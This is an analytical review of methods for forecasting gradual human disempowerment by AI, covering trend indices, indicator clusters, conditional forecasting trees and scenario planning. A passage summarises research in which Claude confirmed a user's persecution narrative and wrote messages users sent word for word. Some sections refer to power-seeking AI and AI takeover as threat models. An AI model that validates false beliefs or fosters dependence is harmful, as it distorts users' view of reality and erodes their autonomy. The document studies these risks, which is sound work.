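Few organisers have waited long enough to check forecasts of this length. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, graded forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in the first round and 34 in the second estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely national borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. On each topic, the researchers compared people who had worked on it professionally with well-educated generalists.

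The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base rate is the share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: all forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear status: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
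| Nuclear status: always the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: all forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: always the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, and error grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders, but the forecasters still beat both simple rules at 25 years. Nuclear experts did especially well, giving an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while border experts did no better than anyone else.

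The score of 0.07 is close to a perfect 0 mainly because few of the cases changed. Someone who always answers 0% scores 1 for each change and 0 for everything else, so their Brier score equals the base rate. Five of the 42 nuclear cases changed within 25 years, which gives a score of 0.12. The forecasters' error was about 40% lower than that. At five years, they did slightly worse than someone who always answered 0%.

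The five changes also came from just three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted in both rounds and India in one. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, that the period was fairly calm, and that 65% of all the answers were zero. The experts had also considered nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did, so a single nuclear war would have reversed their lead on that question.

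A bigger difficulty for gradual disempowerment is that these variables measure rare changes rather than slow trends. "Slow-motion" here means that change affects between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. A nuclear test, for example, is a discrete event with an exact date. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can sometimes forecast rare events decades ahead, but only indirect evidence about forecasting a quantity that drifts a little every year.

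*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, suggests where long-range forecasting is likely to work. It adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's idea that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious. For example, a country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders move for many local reasons. Forecasting a loss of human influence across the economy, culture and the state at once is probably more like forecasting border changes. If so, errors would grow quickly and specialists might have little advantage.

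Forecasters may also underestimate how risk accumulates. If a country has a 20% chance of changing in five years and the risk stays constant, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people in the study who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk implies. Their 25-year nuclear forecasts were still slightly too high on average, so this did no obvious harm there. But someone who started with the right rate for a slow harm and adjusted the same way would underestimate the long-term risk.

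### Choosing indicators that don't repeat each other

A single number is weak evidence about the state of a whole society. In his lecture *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), Tetlock instead proposed clusters of small, resolvable questions that may together inform a large one.

The method is to choose indicators, forecast each one and combine the results. Karger and colleagues illustrate the first step with their white-collar disruption scenario, which they call the "4th Industrial Revolution". The experts who nominated its three early warning signs had to balance how strongly each sign correlated with the long-run outcome against how weakly it correlated with the other signs.

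A little algebra shows why the overlap matters. Suppose there are *n* indicators on a common scale. Each has a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *ρ* with every other indicator. The correlation between their average and the outcome is:

R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If five indicators each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and are only weakly correlated with each other (*ρ* = 0.1), their average has a correlation of 0.76 with the outcome. If they are strongly correlated with each other (*ρ* = 0.8), the average's correlation is only 0.44, hardly better than a single indicator's. Chip sales, AI companies' revenue and spending on data centres would probably all rise in the same boom, so a cluster of those three would contain little more information than one of them.

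Independence between indicators also conflicts with strong correlation with the outcome. If two indicators each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. An organiser who wants independent indicators will usually have to accept ones that are less correlated with the outcome.

For a familiar outcome such as a recession, past data give an estimate of *r*. Nobody has data on a society that lost its influence to AI, so *r* is a guess, however precisely people measure *ρ*. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to ensure that experts pick good signs, and that nobody knows how quickly the link between a sign and the outcome fades. Tetlock said in his lecture that warning signs would need updating every year. Annual updates keep a cluster relevant, but replacing signs that often breaks up the long, consistent series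 people need to measure a slow trend.

### From separate forecasts to an index

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried the whole procedure on technology and security policy. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios for 2025. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension between the US and China, and found measurable quantities for each predictor. Forecasters, most of them graduate students, then forecast those quantities on CSET's site, Foretell.

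The index measures how far the crowd expects a quantity to depart from its past trend. A standard statistical method extends the historical data, and the gap between that projection and the crowd's forecast is the "trend departure". Page and colleagues divide the gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so a volatile series needs a larger gap than a steady one to get the same score. The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9.

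Page and colleagues combined four such departures into a tension score. They also showed what happens to the score if an analyst considers trade especially important and airspace incursions unimportant.

| Quantity | Departure towards more tension | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| US visas for Chinese people with exceptional skills | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
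| Americans' unfavourable views of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Score for tension** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Page and colleagues declined to score the scenarios, because choosing and weighting the predictors would magnify the errors. Their own figures support this concern. Advertisements for remote software jobs had a departure of 5.2, far above any other predictor. One scenario combined a remote, global workforce with falling US–China tension. With equal weights, its five predictors average about 0.9 in its favour, but without the job advertisements the average is about −0.2. They thought the forecasts favoured the two scenarios in which tension rises, but a simple average would have ranked the third scenario first because of the job advertisements alone.

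CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compares the crowd's forecasts with those projections on the first 16 quantities with known outcomes. The crowd's average error was 0.34 on the trend-departure scale, compared with 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on eight quantities and the projections on three, with five ties. The sample is small, and some forecasters may have seen part of the data before they answered. Still, the result is a reason to ask people to forecast slow trends instead of only extrapolating from past data.

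People can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what they mean. In a later study, CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. They agreed about how most factors would affect the relationship, but not about the effect of a stronger US technology sector. Nearly half of those who expected the relationship to improve thought a stronger sector would help, and none of the others did. Anyone building an index would have had to decide whether that indicator counted for or against the outcome before weighting it.

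### A cluster for gradual disempowerment

The measures below, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, illustrate what a cluster of indicators for gradual disempowerment might contain. Each could move in the worrying direction for a harmless reason.

| Area | Possible measure | Worrying direction | Harmless reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of national income | Down | More people live comfortably on pensions and investments |
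| Culture | Share of the most-read articles and most-played songs written mainly by AI, from a yearly audit | Up | People use AI to express ideas of their own |
| State | Share of public revenue from taxes on wages and household spending | Down | The government taxes land or pollution instead |
| Personal reliance | How often people follow wrong AI advice in a yearly test | Up | The advice is usually so good that checking it wastes time |
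| Reversibility | Share of essential services that can run for a week without AI | Down | Services keep a second, independent AI system as a backup |

The measure of personal reliance is a test of behaviour because people may not notice themselves becoming dependent. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and nothing feels like a loss. Oberman models the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, as:

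ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε(now) + η × (1 − ε(now))

Here η is how much each round of advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η / (η + δ). With η at 2% and δ at 1%, a person who began by ignoring the assistant would eventually follow it two-thirds of the time. The equation is a deliberate simplification with no data behind it, but it suggests that a single test soon after people adopt a product could be falsely reassuring, so the test has to be repeated.

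Combining the five measures is harder than combining CSET's four, because reversibility plays a different role from the others. Suppose each measure runs from 0 (no concern) to 1 (extreme concern). One society scores 0.8 on economy, culture, state and reliance but 0 on reversibility, because it could switch back tomorrow. Another scores 0.6 on all five. A simple average gives 0.64 and 0.60, so the society that could switch back looks worse. Multiplying the average of the other four by the reversibility score gives 0 and 0.36. That fits the idea of permanent loss better, but it would also give no weight to a serious decline that people could reverse and never do.

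Trend departure can also miss slow harms because it measures surprise. Suppose workers' share of income falls by half a percentage point every year for 30 years, and the crowd correctly expects this. The total fall is 15 points, but the departure is zero in every year. The scale can also become less sensitive as change continues. US–China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection and scored 1.5, while the larger gap forecast for 2021 scored only 0.9 because the unusual 2019 figure had widened the confidence interval. A cluster for slow harms would also need to report how far each measure has moved since a fixed starting year.

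Even perfect forecasts would not produce a probability of disempowerment. That would also require a threshold for how low the workers' share or the drill result must go before human influence is critically compromised, which Kulveit and colleagues did not specify. Until someone does, a cluster of indicators can show the direction and speed of change, which may be enough for a government deciding whether to investigate.

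### A measured trend in personal reliance

Researchers have begun to collect data on at least one of these areas. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

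Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really theirs, or their actions go against their values. They looked for conversations that could lead to any of these three outcomes. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

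Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample). About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor rather than as disempowerment. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

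The trend comes from a separate dataset of conversations that users chose to send to Anthropic as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. In those conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A forecaster who took the rate from the large sample and the growth from the feedback would mix two populations.

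These conversations also received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor indicator of personal reliance, since it could improve while the problem got worse.

Most of the results concern the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what people did afterward. Some exceptions involved users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the messages felt inauthentic. The study also covers only one company's product. A forecasting question about its next set of figures would depend on Anthropic publishing them and using the same definitions.

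### Voluntary delegation and missing data

People often choose to hand over decisions, and sometimes they are right to. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still see the world accurately and act on their values. A count of delegated decisions would not distinguish them from someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a marriage. An organiser could ask people whether they would delegate the same decision again. But if Oberman is right that growing reliance doesn't feel like a loss, the people who are most dependent may also be the most content.

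Survey results can also change because people understand the question differently. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily as of May 2026, but forecasters there note that some people may think only of chatbots and overlook the AI in their other software. If those workers later realise that this software uses AI, the figure will jump without any change in their work.

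A cluster reduces these problems if its indicators have different weaknesses. An ageing population might lower the workers' share of income, but it would not make people follow wrong advice or leave a hospital unable to run without AI. If all five measures moved together, harmless explanations would require several coincidences. But that argument depends on having all five. Wage and tax figures already exist, while no official body runs a yearly audit of popular culture or a national drill without AI, so an organiser with a small budget could easily end up with only economic indicators.

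Sharma and colleagues faced a similar choice. They were interested in every form of disempowerment but studied individual situations because these were tractable and privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They describe the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured. Their work is still evidence that researchers can create a data series where none existed. A series on reversibility would be the hardest to add, because testing it with a drill means switching off systems that people depend on, which becomes more expensive and dangerous as that dependence grows.

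## Conditional questions that link near-term signs to long-run outcomes

Without past data, forecasters can only guess how closely an indicator tracks gradual disempowerment. Conditional questions require them to quantify that guess by estimating the probability of one outcome if another occurs, such as the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2100 if a certain warning sign appears by 2035. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, thinks such forecasts could make people's vague models of the world easier for others to understand.

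### How a sign informs a distant forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives permanent disempowerment by 2100 a 10% chance, and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2035. If the sign appears, they would raise the 10% to 30%. These answers also determine what they should believe if it doesn't appear, because the two possibilities have to average out to the original 10%:

20% × 30% + 80% × 5% = 10%

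In 2035, a judge can settle whether the sign appeared and give the 20% forecast a Brier score. By then, the forecaster should put the probability of the long-run outcome at either 30% or 5%, depending on whether the sign appeared, and anyone can check whether they changed their mind as they said they would. Nobody can score the 30% forecast before 2100, and it may still be impossible to score then.

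A conditional question connects a belief about the distant future to an observable near-term sign, but the strength of that connection is still the forecaster's opinion. Such questions can be useful even so. Two people who disagree about 2100 may discover that they would agree once they saw the sign, and an organisation that can watch only ten signs can choose the ones that would change its forecast most. These signs are hard to find because an event that would change everyone's mind is often one that hardly anyone expects.

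### Twenty-four interviews and eight raters

In work for the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to find such signs. They used what they call a conditional tree, a series of near-term questions leading to one long-run outcome. The root question, on which the others depend, was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

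Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked for a probability of extinction, then for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee thought of several events, picked the best, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

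The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to rate carefully. Eight superforecasters, who on average gave extinction a 0.25% chance, first spent about a minute on each. Staff used these quick answers, and rankings by five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts, who on average gave extinction a 16.8% chance, rated random selections from part of the list, so each question they saw got only four to six expert ratings.

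Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). If the two kinds were equally informative, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 40. For 2050 to 2070, the interview-based questions were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

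The comparison favoured the interviews because most of the 13 questions had passed a screening for informativeness, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to beat sites that aren't searching for them. The result is weaker evidence on whether the interviews were necessary, since a question writer who understood the scoring method might have done nearly as well alone, and the study had no such comparison group.

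The screening was also unreliable. As a check, the staff included a question about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, which had ranked in the bottom half. The superforecasters gave it almost no value, but the experts ranked it second among the seven 2030 questions they saw, so some of the discarded questions might have done well too.

The method takes a lot of work. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, and each question took staff time to write and review. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and reserving the full procedure for subjects with large research budgets.

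### Putting a number on informativeness

The ratings measure value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to one question to change their belief about another. Here *p* is the forecaster's current probability of the root outcome, and *q* is the chance that the sign appears. The probability of the root outcome is *p*₁ if the sign appears and *p*₀ if it doesn't.

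The study's Appendix 4 measures each change of mind with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new probability *a* from an old one *b* is:

D(a, b) = a × log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The value of information, in bits, is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by their chances:

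VOI = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

A sign scores well if it would change the forecast a lot and has a fair chance of appearing. But a forecaster who is already almost certain that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so even an excellent question gives them very few bits. To make people comparable, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most a forecaster could learn, which is the value of being told the answer to the root question itself:

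H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Percent of maximum = 100 × VOI / H(p)

For example, one superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and the probability of a particular warning sign at 0.5%, and said that the sign would raise the probability of extinction to 10%. These answers imply that the probability of extinction without the sign is about 0.05%.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
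| Change if the sign appears, D(10%, 0.1%) | 0.529 bits |
| Multiplied by its 0.5% chance | 0.00264 bits |
| Change if it doesn't appear, D(0.05%, 0.1%) | 0.00022 bits |
| Multiplied by its 99.5% chance | 0.00022 bits |
| Value of information | 0.00286 bits |
| Maximum, H(0.1%) | 0.0114 bits |
| **Percent of maximum** | **25%** |

This person expected the question to remove a quarter of their uncertainty about extinction, although they gave it only a one-in-200 chance of resolving as "yes". Nearly all of the question's value came from that unlikely outcome.

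The table below gives average ratings for a selection of the questions.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths, ineffectual response | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue keeps doubling every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
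| High AI spending, little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No advanced AI that experts consider aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces it has solved alignment (best platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
| Declining social institutions | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

The top question resolves yes only if AI kills more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. Experts must also judge within two years that the world's response has barely reduced the chance of a repeat. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance on average.

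### The administrative disempowerment question

The runner-up is much closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues. An expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some administrative matter, perhaps by blacklisting them. The expert specified that the harm would be significant and the response inadequate. The finished question resolves "yes" if AI systems in any one country cross at least one of five thresholds by 2030.

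| Area | Threshold | Comparison offered to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1% of the population lose access to a meaningful part of their assets for a year, or domestic organisations and people lose access to assets worth 0.5% of GDP | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy cannot vote in a national election, or have their votes thrown out | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a criminal conviction |
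| Movement | More than 3% of residents face travel restrictions for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016 |
| Internet | More than 10% of the population lose access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months | None |
| Housing and work | The law bars more than 5% of citizens from certain homes or jobs for a year because of AI systems | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

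This question ranks second because of one respondent, whose answer is the worked example above. That respondent's 25% makes up most of the average, while the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. Three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast of extinction, and one would have lowered it. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer because, in a group of eight, one strong opinion may represent a real faction in a larger population. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between individual questions in the main survey.

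The interview-based questions' advantage over platform questions depends less on one unusually high answer than the ranking does. Without that answer, the average for the seven interview-based 2030 questions falls from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still far above the platform questions' average of roughly 0.1%. The experts also rated administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions they saw, although an unusually high answer raised that rating too.

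The institute later posted the question online to see whether it would attract forecasters. By January 2025, the Metaculus version, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters and a community prediction of 7.9%, with a range from 3% to 23%. Manifold's question of the same name was at 34% in late 2025, apparently with five traders. In the original survey, the superforecasters had averaged 16% and the experts 37%. The question was one of the most informative in the study, but few people forecast on it online, and the four groups' estimates differed by a factor of nearly five.

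### From a process to a warning event

The finished question leaves out parts of the expert's idea. It doesn't require an inadequate response, so an incident that the authorities handled well would count. The thresholds also favour short, large failures over long, small ones. A single election in which AI systems wrongly barred 6% of a country's voters would meet the voting threshold, but wrongly barring 4% at every election for thirty years would not.

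The question can also resolve "yes" for reasons that have little to do with people losing influence to machines. A government that ordered AI systems to block legal websites might meet the internet threshold while its officials kept all their power. An overcautious fraud detector might come close to the money threshold if its freezes lasted a year, since nearly 800,000 frozen accounts would be more than 1% of the UK's population if each belonged to a different person.

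A more serious problem is that all five thresholds concern people whom AI prevents from doing something. Those people would usually notice, and many would complain. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, citizens can keep their bank accounts, passports and votes while these become less important. Such a society could decline for decades without meeting any of the thresholds.

One commenter on Manifold objected that most people would take the question's name to mean an AI taking over a national government through manipulation, wealth or force, which was far from the actual criteria. Such a takeover would be a more extreme form of disempowerment, but not a gradual decline.

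The need for resolution criteria only partly explains the question's form, because the expert had proposed a warning shot before anyone wrote criteria. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees generally preferred dramatic, unlikely events to likelier, less dramatic ones, and they suspect that their interview technique encouraged this. Asking someone for an event that would greatly raise their fear of extinction invites dramatic answers. An interviewer could instead ask which trend would worry them most if it continued for ten years.

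### Informative about what?

Every rating in the study is relative to human extinction by 2100. A sign that people were permanently losing their influence would score close to zero if the forecaster expected everyone to survive, even though the formula was working correctly. The method cannot correct a bias in its root question and passes that bias on to the near-term questions it selects.

A possible example of this is the question about declining social institutions, which resolves "yes" if, by 2050, giving by the richest Americans falls sharply, corruption in the US or the EU gets much worse, or autocracy spreads widely. Both groups rated it near the bottom, and on average neither thought a "yes" would make extinction noticeably more likely. They may be right about extinction and still consider the same changes very informative about who will control society.

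The next table uses invented numbers to show how a ranking could reverse. A forecaster considers two signs that might appear by 2050: an AI accident that kills a million people (5% chance) and a steep fall in workers' share of income across the large democracies (30% chance). The forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment a 10% chance.

| Sign | Extinction if it appears | Value for extinction | Disempowerment if it appears | Value for disempowerment |
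|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accident kills a million people | 12% | 6.9% of maximum | 14% | 0.1% of maximum |
| Steep fall in workers' share of income | 3% | 1.0% of maximum | 25% | 14.9% of maximum |

The accident is about seven times as informative as the fall in workers' share when extinction is the root, but the fall in workers' share is more than 100 times as informative when disempowerment is the root. An organiser who used the extinction ratings to choose which sign to track would therefore discard the one that is more informative about disempowerment. The example shows only that the ranking can reverse. Real forecasters might consider the accident informative about both outcomes, and administrative disempowerment did well in the study even though extinction was the root.

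Having an easily defined root question matters less here than in a tournament, because the formula uses only the forecaster's beliefs and no judge ever has to settle the question. This weakens the usual justification for choosing extinction, which is that it is easy to define. In their interview guide, McCaslin and colleagues leave a blank for the outcome and let interviewees interpret it in a common-sense way, since forecasting it isn't the goal. An organiser could therefore use Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment as the root, even though a judge could hardly apply it.

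The drawback is that two raters may understand "meaningful influence" differently, so an average of their ratings would combine judgments about different outcomes. Asking each rater to describe the outcome they have in mind would at least reveal this. At a minute per question, rating the existing 75 questions against a second root would take each forecaster little more than an hour. New interviews would still be needed, because the experts chose these signs with extinction in mind. Some interviewers asked how answers would change with a different root, but the published ratings all concern extinction.

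### Weaknesses of conditional forecasts

A better root question would not solve several general problems. The blogger dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that betting on a conditional question produces a conditional probability, which doesn't reveal what causes what. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* applies the point to futarchy, a proposal to choose policies with the help of such bets. In its example, people with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die partly because they are also richer, thinner and more active. A bettor should therefore predict a lower risk of death for them even if they think the vitamin does nothing.

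*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which there is a one-in-seven chance that Hillary Clinton is elected US president and the US also suffers a nuclear attack. Dividing by her chance of winning gives a one-in-three chance of an attack if she wins. But the link isn't causal, because both events depend on whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea. A voter who chose her opponent to reduce the risk of an attack would have misread the forecast.

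The same could happen with AI. A careless government might let AI run its banking system and also ignore warnings about more dangerous systems. Frozen accounts would then be a sign of greater danger but not a cause of it, so banning automated freezes wouldn't reduce that danger. For the same reason, the gap between Wave 9's forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress may not be due to speed alone. Medical researchers deal with this problem by running randomised trials, but researchers can't randomly assign countries to rapid AI progress.

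A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the outcome it predicts. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict interviewees to causes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat highly rated questions as a list of things to prevent.

Another problem is that platforms usually void a conditional question if its condition fails. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether the policy response would be insufficient. It had 22 forecasters and a community prediction of 69%, and stays open until 2050. If AI hasn't killed that many people by then, there will be no response to judge. A platform with 20 such questions, each with a 5% chance of its condition being met, could expect to score just one. Forecasters have little reason to research a question that will probably be cancelled.

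The study's format avoids some of this waste because the near-term sign gets its own forecast, which resolves either way. But the conditional part is still hard to check. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, or on how best to ask for them. They suggest testing part of this by asking participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their beliefs about extinction change as they predicted.

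Estimates of very small probabilities are also noisy, and the formula can magnify the noise. In the worked example, the superforecaster said that administrative disempowerment would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. If they had said 1%, the question's rating would have fallen from 25% of the maximum to 0.9%. Both answers are far above the superforecaster's initial estimate of 0.1%, and probably no one can reliably tell which is right.

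The superforecasters' quick ratings of the 2030 questions had almost no correlation (0.03) with their careful ratings about two months later. The person who later gave administrative disempowerment 25% had originally given it 1.8%, although the wording hadn't changed. The question about deep learning revenue had a value of zero in every respondent's quick answers, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. Ratings for 2050 to 2070 were far more stable overall, though not for the questions with low scores.

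Many respondents also struggled with the logic. Their first answers sometimes implied that the sign and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. For example, if someone gives a sign a 5% chance and says it would raise the risk of extinction to 10%, their overall estimate for extinction must be at least 0.5%, so a lower initial estimate would be inconsistent. The survey software asked people to revise such answers.

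In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters rated all 16 combinations of four highly rated signs, including administrative disempowerment and the million deaths. On average, they thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely if all four appeared and 0.3 times as likely if none did. But their average forecast of extinction had risen to 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure, mainly because two people had raised theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the increase. The average changed more between surveys than respondents had said it would in response to most of the signs.

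The online version has even less data behind it. On Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, the probability of extinction by 2100 stood at 34% if administrative disempowerment happens and 8% if it doesn't. These estimates apparently come from just two traders.

### Automated questions and market reactions

Two studies from 2026 address the amount of labour the method requires and its reliance on people's guesses about their own future beliefs. Neither repeats the interviews with a larger group or a different root question.

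The easiest way to automate the interviews would be to ask a language model which signs matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can name in advance the factual questions on which their own forecasts will disagree. They generated about 30 forecasts for each of 15 Metaculus events and nine for each of 59 college basketball games, then compared forecasts in pairs to find the real disagreements. The questions the models had named matched those disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have.

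When asked about a possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, for instance, a model predicted that the airline's cash reserves would be decisive. The forecasts differed partly in how much weight they gave a rival airline's recent bankruptcy. In the Metaculus cases, the model was given only the question, while the forecasts also drew on web searches. But in the basketball cases it was given all the same reports and still did badly.

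The test suggests that an organiser should generate many forecasts and compare them instead of trusting a model's first list. Reber and colleagues reduced the computing needed for the comparison by using a small model to match similar questions, which took an estimated 86 times less computing than a full language model would need. The test doesn't measure value of information, because a future event can be very informative even if it is treated the same way in every forecast.

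*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, uses real changes in betting prices instead of people's predictions about their own beliefs. The researchers took 293 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and gave eight language models news articles from before a 30-day window. For each question, each model proposed a related question that would resolve within the window. The researchers then used the same divergence formula to compare the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before the related question resolved with its average in the 24 hours after.

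The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits per question. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, and picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, but scores closely tracked general ability, so newer models may do better. Giving other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions improved their average Brier score on the main questions from 0.198 to 0.176.

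This improves measurement, but it works only for averages over many questions. Dai and colleagues cannot calculate the value of any single question because a market shows only how beliefs changed after the actual outcome, not how they would have changed after a different one. Other news may also have moved the price at the same time. The approach also needs an active market on the root question, which is realistic for an election but not for permanent disempowerment.

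It also rewards sudden news. One Polymarket question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned. One model generated a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits when they made two arrests. Another question required a suspect to be arrested and charged. It scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market had reacted. A slow decline in human influence would create the same difficulty on a larger scale. If people adjusted their beliefs a little every month, the official statistic that confirmed the trend would barely move the price, even if they had learned a lot from the trend.

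## Scenarios as a way to cover gradual outcomes

Forecasters can't start on a trend forecast or a conditional question until someone has named an outcome or a warning sign. A scenario, a detailed account of how one possible future comes about, can help before then. Its writer has to explain why each step leads to the next, and may come across a harm that nobody has written a question about. A scenario can also show which decisions would lead to disempowerment, which a 5% probability of it does not. For example, a city might automate its benefits office, then its appeals tribunal, and ten years later find that no official can explain why anyone's claim failed.

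Scenario planning grew out of nuclear strategy, where planners had no past cases to learn from. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes how analysts at RAND, then a research centre for the US Air Force, first tried to calculate the best strategy. The best strategy in their model was to send ageing turboprop bombers without any bombs, just to overwhelm Soviet air defences. RAND's Herman Kahn suggested writing imaginary case histories instead, to give planners what he called "ersatz experience".

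Such exercises can teach practical lessons even if nobody knows how likely the event is. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. It exposed conflicts between state and federal authorities and a lack of spare hospital capacity, both of which would matter in any large epidemic.

### From driving forces to signposts

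Planners usually begin by listing the forces that could shape the future and choosing two that are both important and uncertain. Combining the extremes of those two forces gives four possible futures. For each one, planners work backwards to determine what must have happened to produce it, a step called backcasting. They then look for signposts, early observations that would suggest one future is becoming more likely than the others. Finally, they test each policy against all four futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that this is needed because a strategy will probably work in some futures and fail in others.

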